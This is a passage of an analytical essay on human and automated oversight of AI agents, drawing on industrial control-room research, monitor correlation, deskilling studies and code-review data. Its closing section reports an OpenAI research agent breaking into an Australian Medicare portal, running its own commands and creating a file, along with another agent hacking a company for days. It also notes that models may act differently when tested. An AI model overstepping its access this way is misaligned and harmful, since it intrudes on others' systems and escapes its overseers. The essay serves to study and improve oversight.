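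An earlier agent's summary may also lead a reviewer to the same wrong conclusion. The Swiss shift engineer came into the room late and identified the broken pipe from the alarm history, without relying on anyone's account. A person or model reviewing an agent's work could similarly look at the result and the raw record before reading the summary. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for work that would be hard to undo.

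### Monitors that make the same mistakes

How much a second automated monitor helps depends on whether it misses the same harmful actions as the first. If each monitor misses a proportion *m* of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both will miss a proportion *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*). The table shows the result when each monitor misses 10%.

| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Harmful actions that both miss, out of 1,000 |
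|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

Adding a second monitor reduces the number of missed actions from 100 to 10 if the two monitors miss actions independently, but only to 55 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second monitor also adds false flags. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and these errors are independent, together they flag nearly 2% of them.

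There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

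These results concern test answers and scores, so they do not give a value of *r* for monitors that watch agents. They do show that it is unsafe to assume *r* is zero, and buying the second monitor from another company may help less than it seems. People with the same training also make the same mistakes, as the Swiss crews did when they followed the computer's cooling advice.

Giving a second monitor different information may matter more than using a different model. The Swiss board operators had much the same training as their supervisor, but they were looking at a graph and the supervisor at a procedure. The retailer could use one model for both of its monitors. One would check the agent's commands, and the other would compare a sample of old and new orders and work out what the warehouse would do with each. The second monitor would be much more likely to find that customers who had planned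 to collect their furniture were now getting deliveries. It might still treat the difference as formatting, so someone from the warehouse should probably check a few orders too.

### Dividing oversight among several people

One way to divide the work is by Gaube and colleagues' three levels of oversight. Someone correcting an agent in real time sees a single case, while someone reviewing several weeks of results can see a pattern. Passi and Singh require an overseer to provide knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention, which is also easier for several people than for one. The retailer's developer understands the database and the warehouse manager understands the deliveries, so neither has to learn the other's whole job.

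However, these people have to share information, and every question takes somebody's attention. If three colleagues each ask the developer how the migration is going every 20 minutes, they will interrupt the developer nine times an hour. A shared page showing which step the agent has reached would prevent most of these interruptions, much like the status information that Carvalho and colleagues wanted to distribute around the plant. The developer's colleagues would still need a way to interrupt when something looked wrong, preferably one not also used for routine questions.

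Several overseers may also each assume that another has dealt with a problem. The Swiss board operators and the shift engineer all knew about the broken steam pipe, but none told the supervisor. Naming one person to make the final decision would help, as long as the others must still report what they find and do not treat that person's approval as proof that nothing is wrong.

During the Brazilian shutdown, that person was the supervisor, who also had to sign every work permit while technicians queued to see him. Carvalho and colleagues recommend having a senior operator help with permits during planned shutdowns. A company with many agents could similarly have a colleague handle routine approvals while the main overseer watches the work. The colleague would have to know the work well enough to recognise when a routine request contains a warning, as it did when the technician asked about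 a test that required a cold reactor.

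## Staying able to judge the process

Control-room operators get to know a plant largely by running it, which is how the Brazilian reactor operator had learned about the spray. They pick up this knowledge while doing other work, so when a computer takes over part of that work, they lose the practice it gave them, usually without anyone intending it.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained why this matters most when something goes wrong. Designers who think of operators as unreliable automate everything they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, typically watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails. Both tasks require knowledge that people acquire by controlling the process, which the operators now rarely do. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is behaving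 strangely, which requires more skill than usual even though they have had less practice.

The problem may take years to appear, because the first operators of a newly automated plant have often run one by hand. In 1983 Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations of operators to have. After a plant has run well for a decade, managers might conclude that operators need little practice, when the plant had depended on people who practised for years before automation.

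Watching an automated process is no easier than taking control of it. When very little happens, people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour, so an alarm system has to detect the unlikely faults. It is unclear who will notice if the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a computer can be an impossible task, even for a fully practised operator. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. And if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to say why the operator should prevail when the two disagree.

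She argued mostly from other people's experiments and from examples, and gave no figures for how fast operators lose their skills. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The reviewers were looking for cases where the ironies persisted, so their review cannot show how common such cases are.

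### Manual skill, understanding and current awareness

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. According to Bainbridge, someone who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again. During a fault, this person will also find it hard to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy control is causing a swing.

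Operators use their understanding of how the process behaves to work out what to try in an unfamiliar situation. They recall this knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain much from classroom teaching without practice.

Current awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is happening today and what to expect next. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Unlike the other two, it is something operators can lose in an afternoon and recover in half an hour, but they may not have that long in an emergency.

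For someone who supervises AI agents, losing manual skill probably matters least. The furniture retailer's developer can look up a forgotten command more easily than the reason a blank date might be a problem. Even an expert who returns after the agent has worked alone for six hours doesn't know the current state of the work, and more programming practice would not help with that.

It also matters whether the person ever had the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay, through disuse, of a skill someone once had. In principle, the remedy is simply to start practising again. A newcomer who has only supervised agents would need to learn the work for the first time, possibly from colleagues who have stopped doing it.

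### What experienced operators know

A mental model usually means a person's understanding of how something works. Klein, Besuijen and colleagues found this definition too narrow when they studied eight petrochemical panel operators for the Center for Operator Performance. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* gives their revised list: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds, and confusions. Klein describes confusions in terms of anticipation in an interview with Farnam Street, so the term probably means knowing where people are likely to misread the system.

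The Brazilian crew's knowledge of the blocked circuit covers the first three parts. Knowing that a scaffold can make a finished boiler look unfinished would count as knowledge of a confusion. Evidence from eight operators is enough to show that the old definition left something out, but not that the new one is complete.

Engineers can put most of the first part in a manual. People learn much of the rest when something goes wrong, so they learn little of it at a plant where that rarely happens.

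An overseer of AI agents needs such a model of the work (for the retailer, orders and deliveries) and another of the agent. The model of the agent goes out of date much faster, because AI companies replace their AI models every few months. A developer may have learned that one AI model invents missing values and added an instruction to prevent it. The next might not need the instruction, or might follow it so literally that it stops at every empty field. Knowledge of how people misunderstand agents probably lasts longest, because people are likely to go on mistaking an agent's plan for an account of what it did.

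Overseers have little time to learn about each model. If an overseer carefully checks *n* runs and never sees a certain fault, they can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 3/*n* of runs. Checking five runs every working day for three months gives about 325 runs, so the fault could still occur in nearly 1% of runs. Then a new model arrives and the overseer has to start again, at least in part.

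On the other hand, an overseer of agents can easily repeat old situations. The retailer could keep every task an agent got wrong and give them all to the new model in an afternoon. This would show which known faults remain, but not which new ones the model has.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It contends that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires: "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question a conclusion, so they become less able to do so when it matters, and approval fatigue makes this worse.

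They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on users' approval, and a tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. Even if nobody at the company intends it, training may then make the next agent produce more such plans, which receive even less scrutiny.

This position paper draws its evidence from other people's work, including reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, users who took fluency or citations as a sign of accuracy, developers' shortcuts in review, and programmers' complaints about babysitting an agent's output. Most of this concerns people who used AI to do a task or trusted it too much on one occasion. It does not show that the same people became worse at supervising. The developers who trusted passing tests, for example, may have done so before they had agents. The feedback loop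 is plausible but untested. Mitchell and colleagues have better support for their more modest claim that agent systems give overseers little help staying attentive and informed.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and expects the user to authorise each plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code do interrupt it more often than beginners.

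They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can mislead and that no display can fix an exhausting schedule. The browser-agent study partly supports this, since a clearer display left people more confident in wrong answers. To the remaining objection, that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, they reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that rules already require oversight, and that training on users' preferences rewards agreeable answers. These replies justify overseeing present systems but cannot settle how much human oversight much better systems would need.

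### Measurements in medicine

Doctors offer some of the best long-term data because they repeat the same examination many times, with and without AI. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 examinations. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, about a fifth.

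*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the criticisms. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3%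 afterwards, but after adjustment for differences between patients there was almost no change from before to after. Six of the 13 did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

This does not rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Both studies may also be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided examinations during a period when the doctors were using AI for others. Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI first, and suggest that any loss may disappear once it is gone. If so, the doctors had probably changed how they looked at the screen rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

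AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and compared only six people.

### Experiments with programmers and fractions

The experiment closest to overseeing coding agents tested people learning something new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI chat assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them, and then took a quiz without AI. In an earlier pilot, about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

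The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill an overseer would need most. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned.

Scores seem to have depended a good deal on what people asked the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest but averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65% and were nearly as fast. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who were already better learners may simply have asked better questions.

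Larger experiments used simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people practised fractions for about ten minutes, some with an AI that already had the answers, and then did three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57%, against 74% for the others. The researchers had dropped people who could not do fractions, but such people could go unnoticed in the AI group by copying answers, which could have widened the gap. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, tested everyone beforehand and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%. The loss was mostly among those who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers.

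These results make it likely that people learn less when AI does the part they are trying to learn. They provide little evidence about how fast an expert's skills decline. None of the experiments followed people who supervised agents for months. The endoscopists kept operating the instrument themselves, so they had more practice than a developer who delegates a whole migration. Shen and Tamkin predict that agents will impair learning more than their chat assistant did, because users have to think less about what to ask.

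### Friction, rotation and practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Running the process by hand may also have kept the operators in practice, although they presumably did it without permission and reduced production somewhat.

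She also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The retailer's agent similarly hid a problem when it filled in the blank dates. A script that stopped at the first blank would have been less convenient, but the developer would have learned that something was wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a longer list of ways to support overseers. One is deliberate friction, which makes overseers think before approving, for instance by having them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption an approval rests on. Others are breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that require these measures.

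*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) gives some experimental support for a related idea. In the experiment, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer, and raised by about 50% the odds that they would solve a test problem unaided. Awarding more points for working without full answers had no detectable effect. The effect of feedback on overseers may well be smaller, because a learner who wants to master fractions has more reason to heed it than a developer who wants to finish the day's work.

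Rotation gives people a rest and varied practice, but each newcomer lacks current awareness, a drawback that Bainbridge's distinction makes clear. If overseers change every two hours and each needs 20 minutes to find out what the agents are doing, they spend a sixth of their time catching up. Rotating weekly, with breaks to deal with fatigue, would preserve more awareness.

Companies also need a way to tell whether the practice works, because good results with AI can hide a lack of skill. In the puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored better while using AI than they later did alone. Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On* and likewise argues that people with very different skills can produce equal work with AI. Supervised contests that ban AI appear to reveal the difference in skill.

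Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to alert people, who would then stop trusting it. The retailer could get most of the benefit by giving overseers old traces with known faults as an exercise, separate from live work. They would practise finding errors, which they need more than practice at typing code, and would have no reason to distrust the current agent.

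### When machines do the task better

All this practice may be wasted if machines are better at the task. Sánchez describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. Keeping those doctors in practice would not have closed the gap, and giving them the final say may have made the results worse. Bainbridge's impossible task also supports this objection. If a person cannot usefully check a better decision-maker, their skill is worth preserving mainly for when the machine is unavailable.

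The objection is convincing for tasks where tests on similar cases show that the machine is reliably better. But an overseer does more than repeat the agent's task, and different parts of the job require different knowledge.

| What the overseer does | What it mostly depends on | At the furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a fault in the agent's code | Task skill | Spots the line that fills in blank dates |
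| Takes over when the agent stops | Task skill and current awareness | Completes or reverses a half-finished switch |
| Decides what to test | Both task skill and purpose | Compares delivery dates before and after |
| Judges whether the result is useful | Knowing what the work is for | Knows that a blank means collection |
| Decides which loss to accept | Knowing what the work is for | Weighs a late migration against wrong deliveries |

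Better machines will probably take over most of the first row, and perhaps the second. Better programming skills would not teach them what a blank date means to the warehouse, but somebody can tell them. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described writing down standards they had previously kept in their heads so that AI could follow them. The study concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. An agent that had the retailer's standards in writing, and asked about cases they didn't cover, would need much less from its overseer.

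But people learn what work is for much as they learn how to do it. The warehouse staff know about blank dates because they deal with customers who come to collect their furniture. If agents also take over the scheduling and the customers' messages, fewer employees will come across a blank date, and eventually nobody may think to write the rule down. A morning in the warehouse might therefore better prepare the developer to oversee the next migration than doing one by hand would.

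## The argument that AI oversight drops these functions, premise by premise

A company that gives work to AI agents can turn an operator's written duties into permission settings, monitors and reviews, but nobody can transfer duties that were never written down. The case for worrying about this runs as follows:

1. Informal functions prevent more harm than they cause.
2. The work that companies give to AI agents needs the same functions.
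3. Current oversight designs do not supply them.
4. Nothing else supplies them.
5. Their absence will therefore cause harm that formal measures do not show.

The conclusion is that harm will occur and that it will not appear in the figures companies watch. The premises support only the first claim. The second depends on a further assumption that formal measures mostly track what the procedures already cover. The premises may also hold for some functions and fail for others. For example, operators in the same plant could do a lot of good by looking out for leaks but more harm than good by silencing alarms.

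### Accidents are counted and rescues are not

It is hard to measure whether operators' unassigned work helps on balance, because investigators study accidents closely but hardly anyone records the problems that people prevent. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), compares this with a problem from the Second World War. Analysts mapped the bullet holes in aircraft that returned from missions and at first wanted to put armour where the holes clustered. Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where these aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Aviation safety data have the reverse gap, since they describe the flights that went wrong and leave out nearly all the others.

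This affects decisions about automation. NASA researchers cite an estimate that human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents. Uber, which was planning a flying taxi service in 2016, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that it was safest to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

In slides from the same project, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) compares accidents with flights that ended safely. Between 2007 and 2016, jets worldwide made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. But pilots also deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights, or about 48.8 million flights over the decade. For every accident involving human error, there were roughly 157,000 flights on which pilots managed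 a malfunction and nothing serious happened.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares accidents with malfunctions, and most malfunctions would presumably not have caused an accident even if the pilots had done nothing. Pilots prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to if more than about one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would otherwise have ended in an accident, and the real share is probably much higher. However, the realistic alternative to a pilot is better automation, which could also have handled some of the malfunctions. Pilots also handle many of them with a checklist, which is assigned work. The calculation is a good argument against judging people by accident reports alone, but it is weak evidence about informal functions in particular.

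The NASA project has some evidence that unassigned work is common. In a survey of airport tower controllers, 75% said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that their written rules did not specify. Another analysis, of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, found that only 12.4% fully kept to the published arrival route and heights. Since flying is very safe, most of the deviations can't have been very dangerous. But the crews may have been avoiding a storm, obeying a controller or just flying a little high, so this doesn't show how often the deviations helped.

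Pilots and controllers rarely report such adjustments because they regard them as part of the job. A count of these adjustments could also be too high. Holbrook and colleagues found that existing lists of good behaviour tend to include whatever came before a good outcome, whether or not it contributed.

The researchers tried a more careful method on flight recorder data from 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast at 1,000 feet during descent. An algorithm learned which earlier conditions tended to precede the excess speed. The researchers then looked for flights that had met those conditions without ending up too fast, and found pilots who had reset the speed or slowed the descent in time. A company could similarly search its agents' traces for runs that resembled past failures until somebody stepped in.

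### Smaller crews

Researchers can avoid the counting problem by giving different crews the same fault. Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau did this for the US nuclear regulator in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (2000), putting eight crews from the Loviisa power station in Finland through five simulated accidents each. Four crews used Loviisa's conventional training simulator, where the researchers compared teams of four with teams of three. The other four used an experimental control room in Norway with compact computer workstations and more automation, where the researchers compared teams of four with teams of two.

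Full crews did better in the conventional control room, but in the advanced one, crews of two did better than crews of four. Across both control rooms, small crews completed the critical tasks about as well as full ones, but they dropped tasks they did not consider critical and were worse at cooling and stabilising the plant afterwards. The supervisor took on most of the extra work, and in the two-person crews also had to work as one of the operators. Both supervisors who did this worried about losing their overview of the plant, and about being left alone in the control room while their colleague went to check something.

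So having fewer people did not simply make operation less safe. With four crews at each site, a couple of unusually good ones could have produced the pattern. The simulated plant in Norway also responded more slowly, which gave people more time. Still, a control room designed for two people plausibly works better with two. Observers also rated teamwork higher in Norway, where the operators sat close together around a shared overview display, although the observers agreed only moderately in their ratings. If the display was the reason, the designers had deliberately supplied some of what crews elsewhere get from overhearing one another.

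The researchers didn't measure informal functions. But if busy crews drop whatever seems least critical, work that nobody has assigned or will ask about is probably among the first things they drop.

### The cost of new technology

In *Technological Advances, Human Performance, and the Operation of Nuclear Facilities*, Corrado (2017) collected serious incidents at American nuclear facilities from 1955 to 2010 and attributed 22 of them to human error after new technology changed the operator's job. These 22 cost an average of $382.5 million in 2005 dollars, compared with $54.3 million for 31 other incidents. The median costs were $61.5 million and $9.5 million, respectively.

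Four very expensive incidents, including the accident at Three Mile Island, make up three-quarters of the total cost of the 22 incidents. Without them, the average falls to about $114 million, still twice the other group's average. More seriously, the other 31 incidents include leaking pipes, electrocuted workers and a shutdown over seismic readings, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of new technology from the effect of human error, which may be expensive with old equipment too. Corrado also sorted the incidents himself, and although colleagues agreed with his sorting, they started from information he had given them.

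Neither group includes accidents that new technology prevented. This is the same counting problem as before, but here it makes the machines look worse instead of the people.

In a follow-up, he examined 12 plants from 2008 to 2013. Those that spent more on upgrades ran closer to full capacity and reported more incidents, but the incidents were minor. Together, the two results are consistent with new equipment causing many small problems, usually paying for itself, and occasionally confusing someone at a critical moment.

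### Plants designed for few operators

Industrial gas companies already run many air separation plants, which split air into oxygen and nitrogen, from remote centres that each cover several sites. This is good evidence that a simple, well-understood process doesn't need a crew in its control room to do this informal work, though technicians still visit and may notice some of what a crew would.

There is less experience with reactors. NuScale, an American company, designed a control room from which three licensed operators would run up to 12 small reactors, but nobody has built such a plant. *Development of an Advanced Integrated Operations Concept for Hybrid Control Rooms* (Kovesdi, Mohon and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that would let one operator supervise many of an existing plant's activities from a single workstation. Its software monitors the equipment for signs of failure,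 suggests a diagnosis and directs the operator to the matching procedure. A field worker who completes a step can send a comment to the control room. The system is mainly meant to cut the cost of operation and maintenance. The researchers have built it in a simulator laboratory at Idaho National Laboratory, so it has no operating record.

The comment box is sensible because it lets field workers mention things that procedures don't cover. But someone still has to be there to notice a leak. If the savings come from sending fewer people out, a tank may drain without anyone reporting it.

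Capable people probably make a system safer when its designers relied on them, and a good redesign can remove much of that reliance. Neither finding establishes that operators' unassigned work does more good than harm, and the habitual overfilling at Texas City shows how much harm it can do. The premise is most believable for noticing and reporting trouble, because a mistaken report usually wastes only a phone call.

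### Where the comparison with plants fails

Software differs from a plant in ways that make some informal functions less necessary. Developers can usually undo a change to code, whereas an operator can't undo the overfilling of a tower. The program that stores the code also records each change, which is how He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, could count how often a company's developers reversed one. Developers can also use test copies and repeat old tasks. A quirk that one user discovers in a model is likely to affect every copy of that model, so thousands of people can learn from the discovery, while an operator's knowledge of a sticking valve is useful in only one plant.

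All this reduces the need to notice trouble early, since trouble found late may do little harm. It also means people rarely have to work around a badly fitting rule, because they can change it. But someone still has to notice the mistake, and restoring data won't bring back the furniture retailer's lorries. A company also can't undo an agent's intrusion into someone else's server.

Other differences make informal functions more necessary. A valve opens when signalled to, but an agent has to interpret its instructions, and a reasonable instruction can lead to an action nobody intended. An agent's behaviour may also change with each new version. Unlike a pump, a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it does in ordinary use. If tests are a poorer guide to ordinary behaviour, it becomes more important for someone to know what ordinary behaviour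 looks like, which is much of what operators know about a plant.

The comparison therefore holds only for some work. An agent that writes a self-contained program with thorough tests probably needs little of what operators do informally. An agent that handles orders, sends messages or uses other organisations' systems needs more of it, especially where the purpose of the work is mostly unwritten.

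### Room for unassigned work

The premise that current designs do not supply informal functions is nearly true by definition, because a function that a design assigned would no longer be informal. At the Brazilian plant, the operators supplied these functions and the designers did not. The operators could do so because they were in the room, could see what was happening, had some time to spare and wanted the plant to run. It is more useful to ask whether AI oversight leaves anyone in that position.

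*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar where researchers discussed what makes oversight effective. In one proposal, the overseer needs enough control over the system, suitable access to what is going on, and intentions that fit the role. A person who meets these conditions could well do informal work too. The EU's AI Act partly requires them for high-risk systems, since a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act specifies little about technical design, exempts systems that perform only a preparatory task, and puts no duty on people who use AI privately. It would probably not cover the furniture retailer's migration.

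Time may be harder to secure than authority. At a software company studied by He and colleagues, the chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The total number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5.

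During the study, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines the human review shares with the growth in volume.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
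| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes in total than before, so human review did not collapse, but the number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on roughly three changes a month and gave about twice as many silent approvals as before, as one would expect if reviewers' attention is limited. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but a reviewer with twice as many changes to get through has less time to question a line that looks fine.

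This is one company, and a keen adopter of AI, so it may have gone further than most. Its experience does support the more useful form of the premise. The company's process still included reviewers, but they had less and less room, relative to the amount of work, to do more than approve it.

### People who do the work unseen

Users may be doing it instead. At the same seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described what she calls "everyday oversight", in which users investigate, document and publicise the failures of algorithms without being asked. She says they often find harms that experts' formal audits miss, particularly harms to marginalised groups. This is close to an informal function, except that the users don't work for the company. Eslami also presented WeAudit, a platform she developed with users and people in the industry to help the public do such auditing on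 a larger scale.

Colleagues also do some of this work. In the survey behind *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of developers who often used generative AI said it had not reduced the time they spent on code review. One participant complained that AI saved time for colleagues who used it to produce content, while others had to spend disproportionately more time reviewing and correcting the results. Another was satisfied with the tradeoff, because AI had improved quality and, even with the extra work, took far less time than doing everything by hand. These are individual impressions, and reviewing code is partly an assigned duty. But the time people spend correcting a colleague's AI output is unlikely to be attributed to the AI.

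So the claim that nothing else supplies informal functions is too strong. Users, colleagues and customers supply some of these functions, and they far outnumber the operators in any control room. But a customer's complaint about an unwanted sofa may never reach anyone who knows that an agent filled in the date. Users also can't stop a system the way an operator can stop a power increase. And a company that doesn't know it depends on this informal work may eliminate it by accident, for instance by letting a chatbot answer the complaints.

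AI overseers could take over much more, since they can read far more than people can. At the company that He and colleagues describe, AI tools reviewed most changes within months, and the available quality measures did not get worse. Looking for anything odd is no longer informal once a company asks a model to do it, but this hardly matters if the model does it well.

It matters more when an AI system is meant to act on its own initiative. The Brazilian operators were useful partly because they did things nobody had told them to do, which is also what people fear from an AI agent. A company can safely encourage a monitor to report problems outside its instructions, since a mistaken report wastes only a few minutes, but it has much more reason to worry about a monitor that fixes those problems itself. AI is therefore better suited to noticing trouble and checking colleagues' work than to workarounds,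 at least until people can tell good initiative from bad in advance.

### Doubled output and flat reverts

The software company's data is some evidence against the conclusion that hidden harm will follow. If reviewers had been quietly catching many serious faults, the company should have had to reverse more changes once reviewers commented on a smaller share of them. Instead, the proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Each developer submitted about 1.4 times as many reversals as before they used AI, but their total output grew 1.8 times.

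Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, and new features to 2.1 times. He and his colleagues had no data on whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They did find that fixes were no more likely than new features to follow in the one or two weeks after an AI-authored change. They take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

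Flat reverts are what one would expect if the harm were hidden, but also what one would expect if nothing were wrong, so they do little to support the argument. If a rise in reverts would have counted as evidence of harm, the absence of a rise is some evidence against it, and makes a large, immediate loss of quality less likely. It does little to rule out faults like the retailer's, which somebody would repair by correcting the orders and apologising to customers, perhaps without reverting any code.

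Slow harm is harder to rule out. Holbrook and colleagues note that in a system as safe as commercial aviation, accident statistics may take up to six years to show whether a safety measure worked. Software fails more often, so the figures should come in faster, but AI models change every few months. A company could learn more by recording who found each fault, how long it had existed, and whether finding it was that person's job. If outsiders found a growing share of the faults, or found them later, informal work inside the company would probably be disappearing, even if the number of reverts stayed flat.

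### Who found the Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long harm can go unnoticed. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the portal's server, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

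| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| Email until the agency saw it | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| Agency saw it until the prime minister's office knew | 11 to 19 September | 8 |

OpenAI's own security team discovered the breach by reviewing the logs of billions of training and evaluation runs. This counts in favour of formal oversight, because the breach might never have been found without such logs. But the team was reviewing them because of an earlier failure. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing OpenAI, reports that the review followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent hacked for days in that incident, according to people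 quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, and OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

The Medicare agent case is better evidence that formal measures can miss harm for weeks than that informal work would have prevented it. Nobody can read billions of runs, though anyone reading this one would surely have wondered why research on medical spending involved creating a file on a government server. An automated monitor could easily look for this kind of action.

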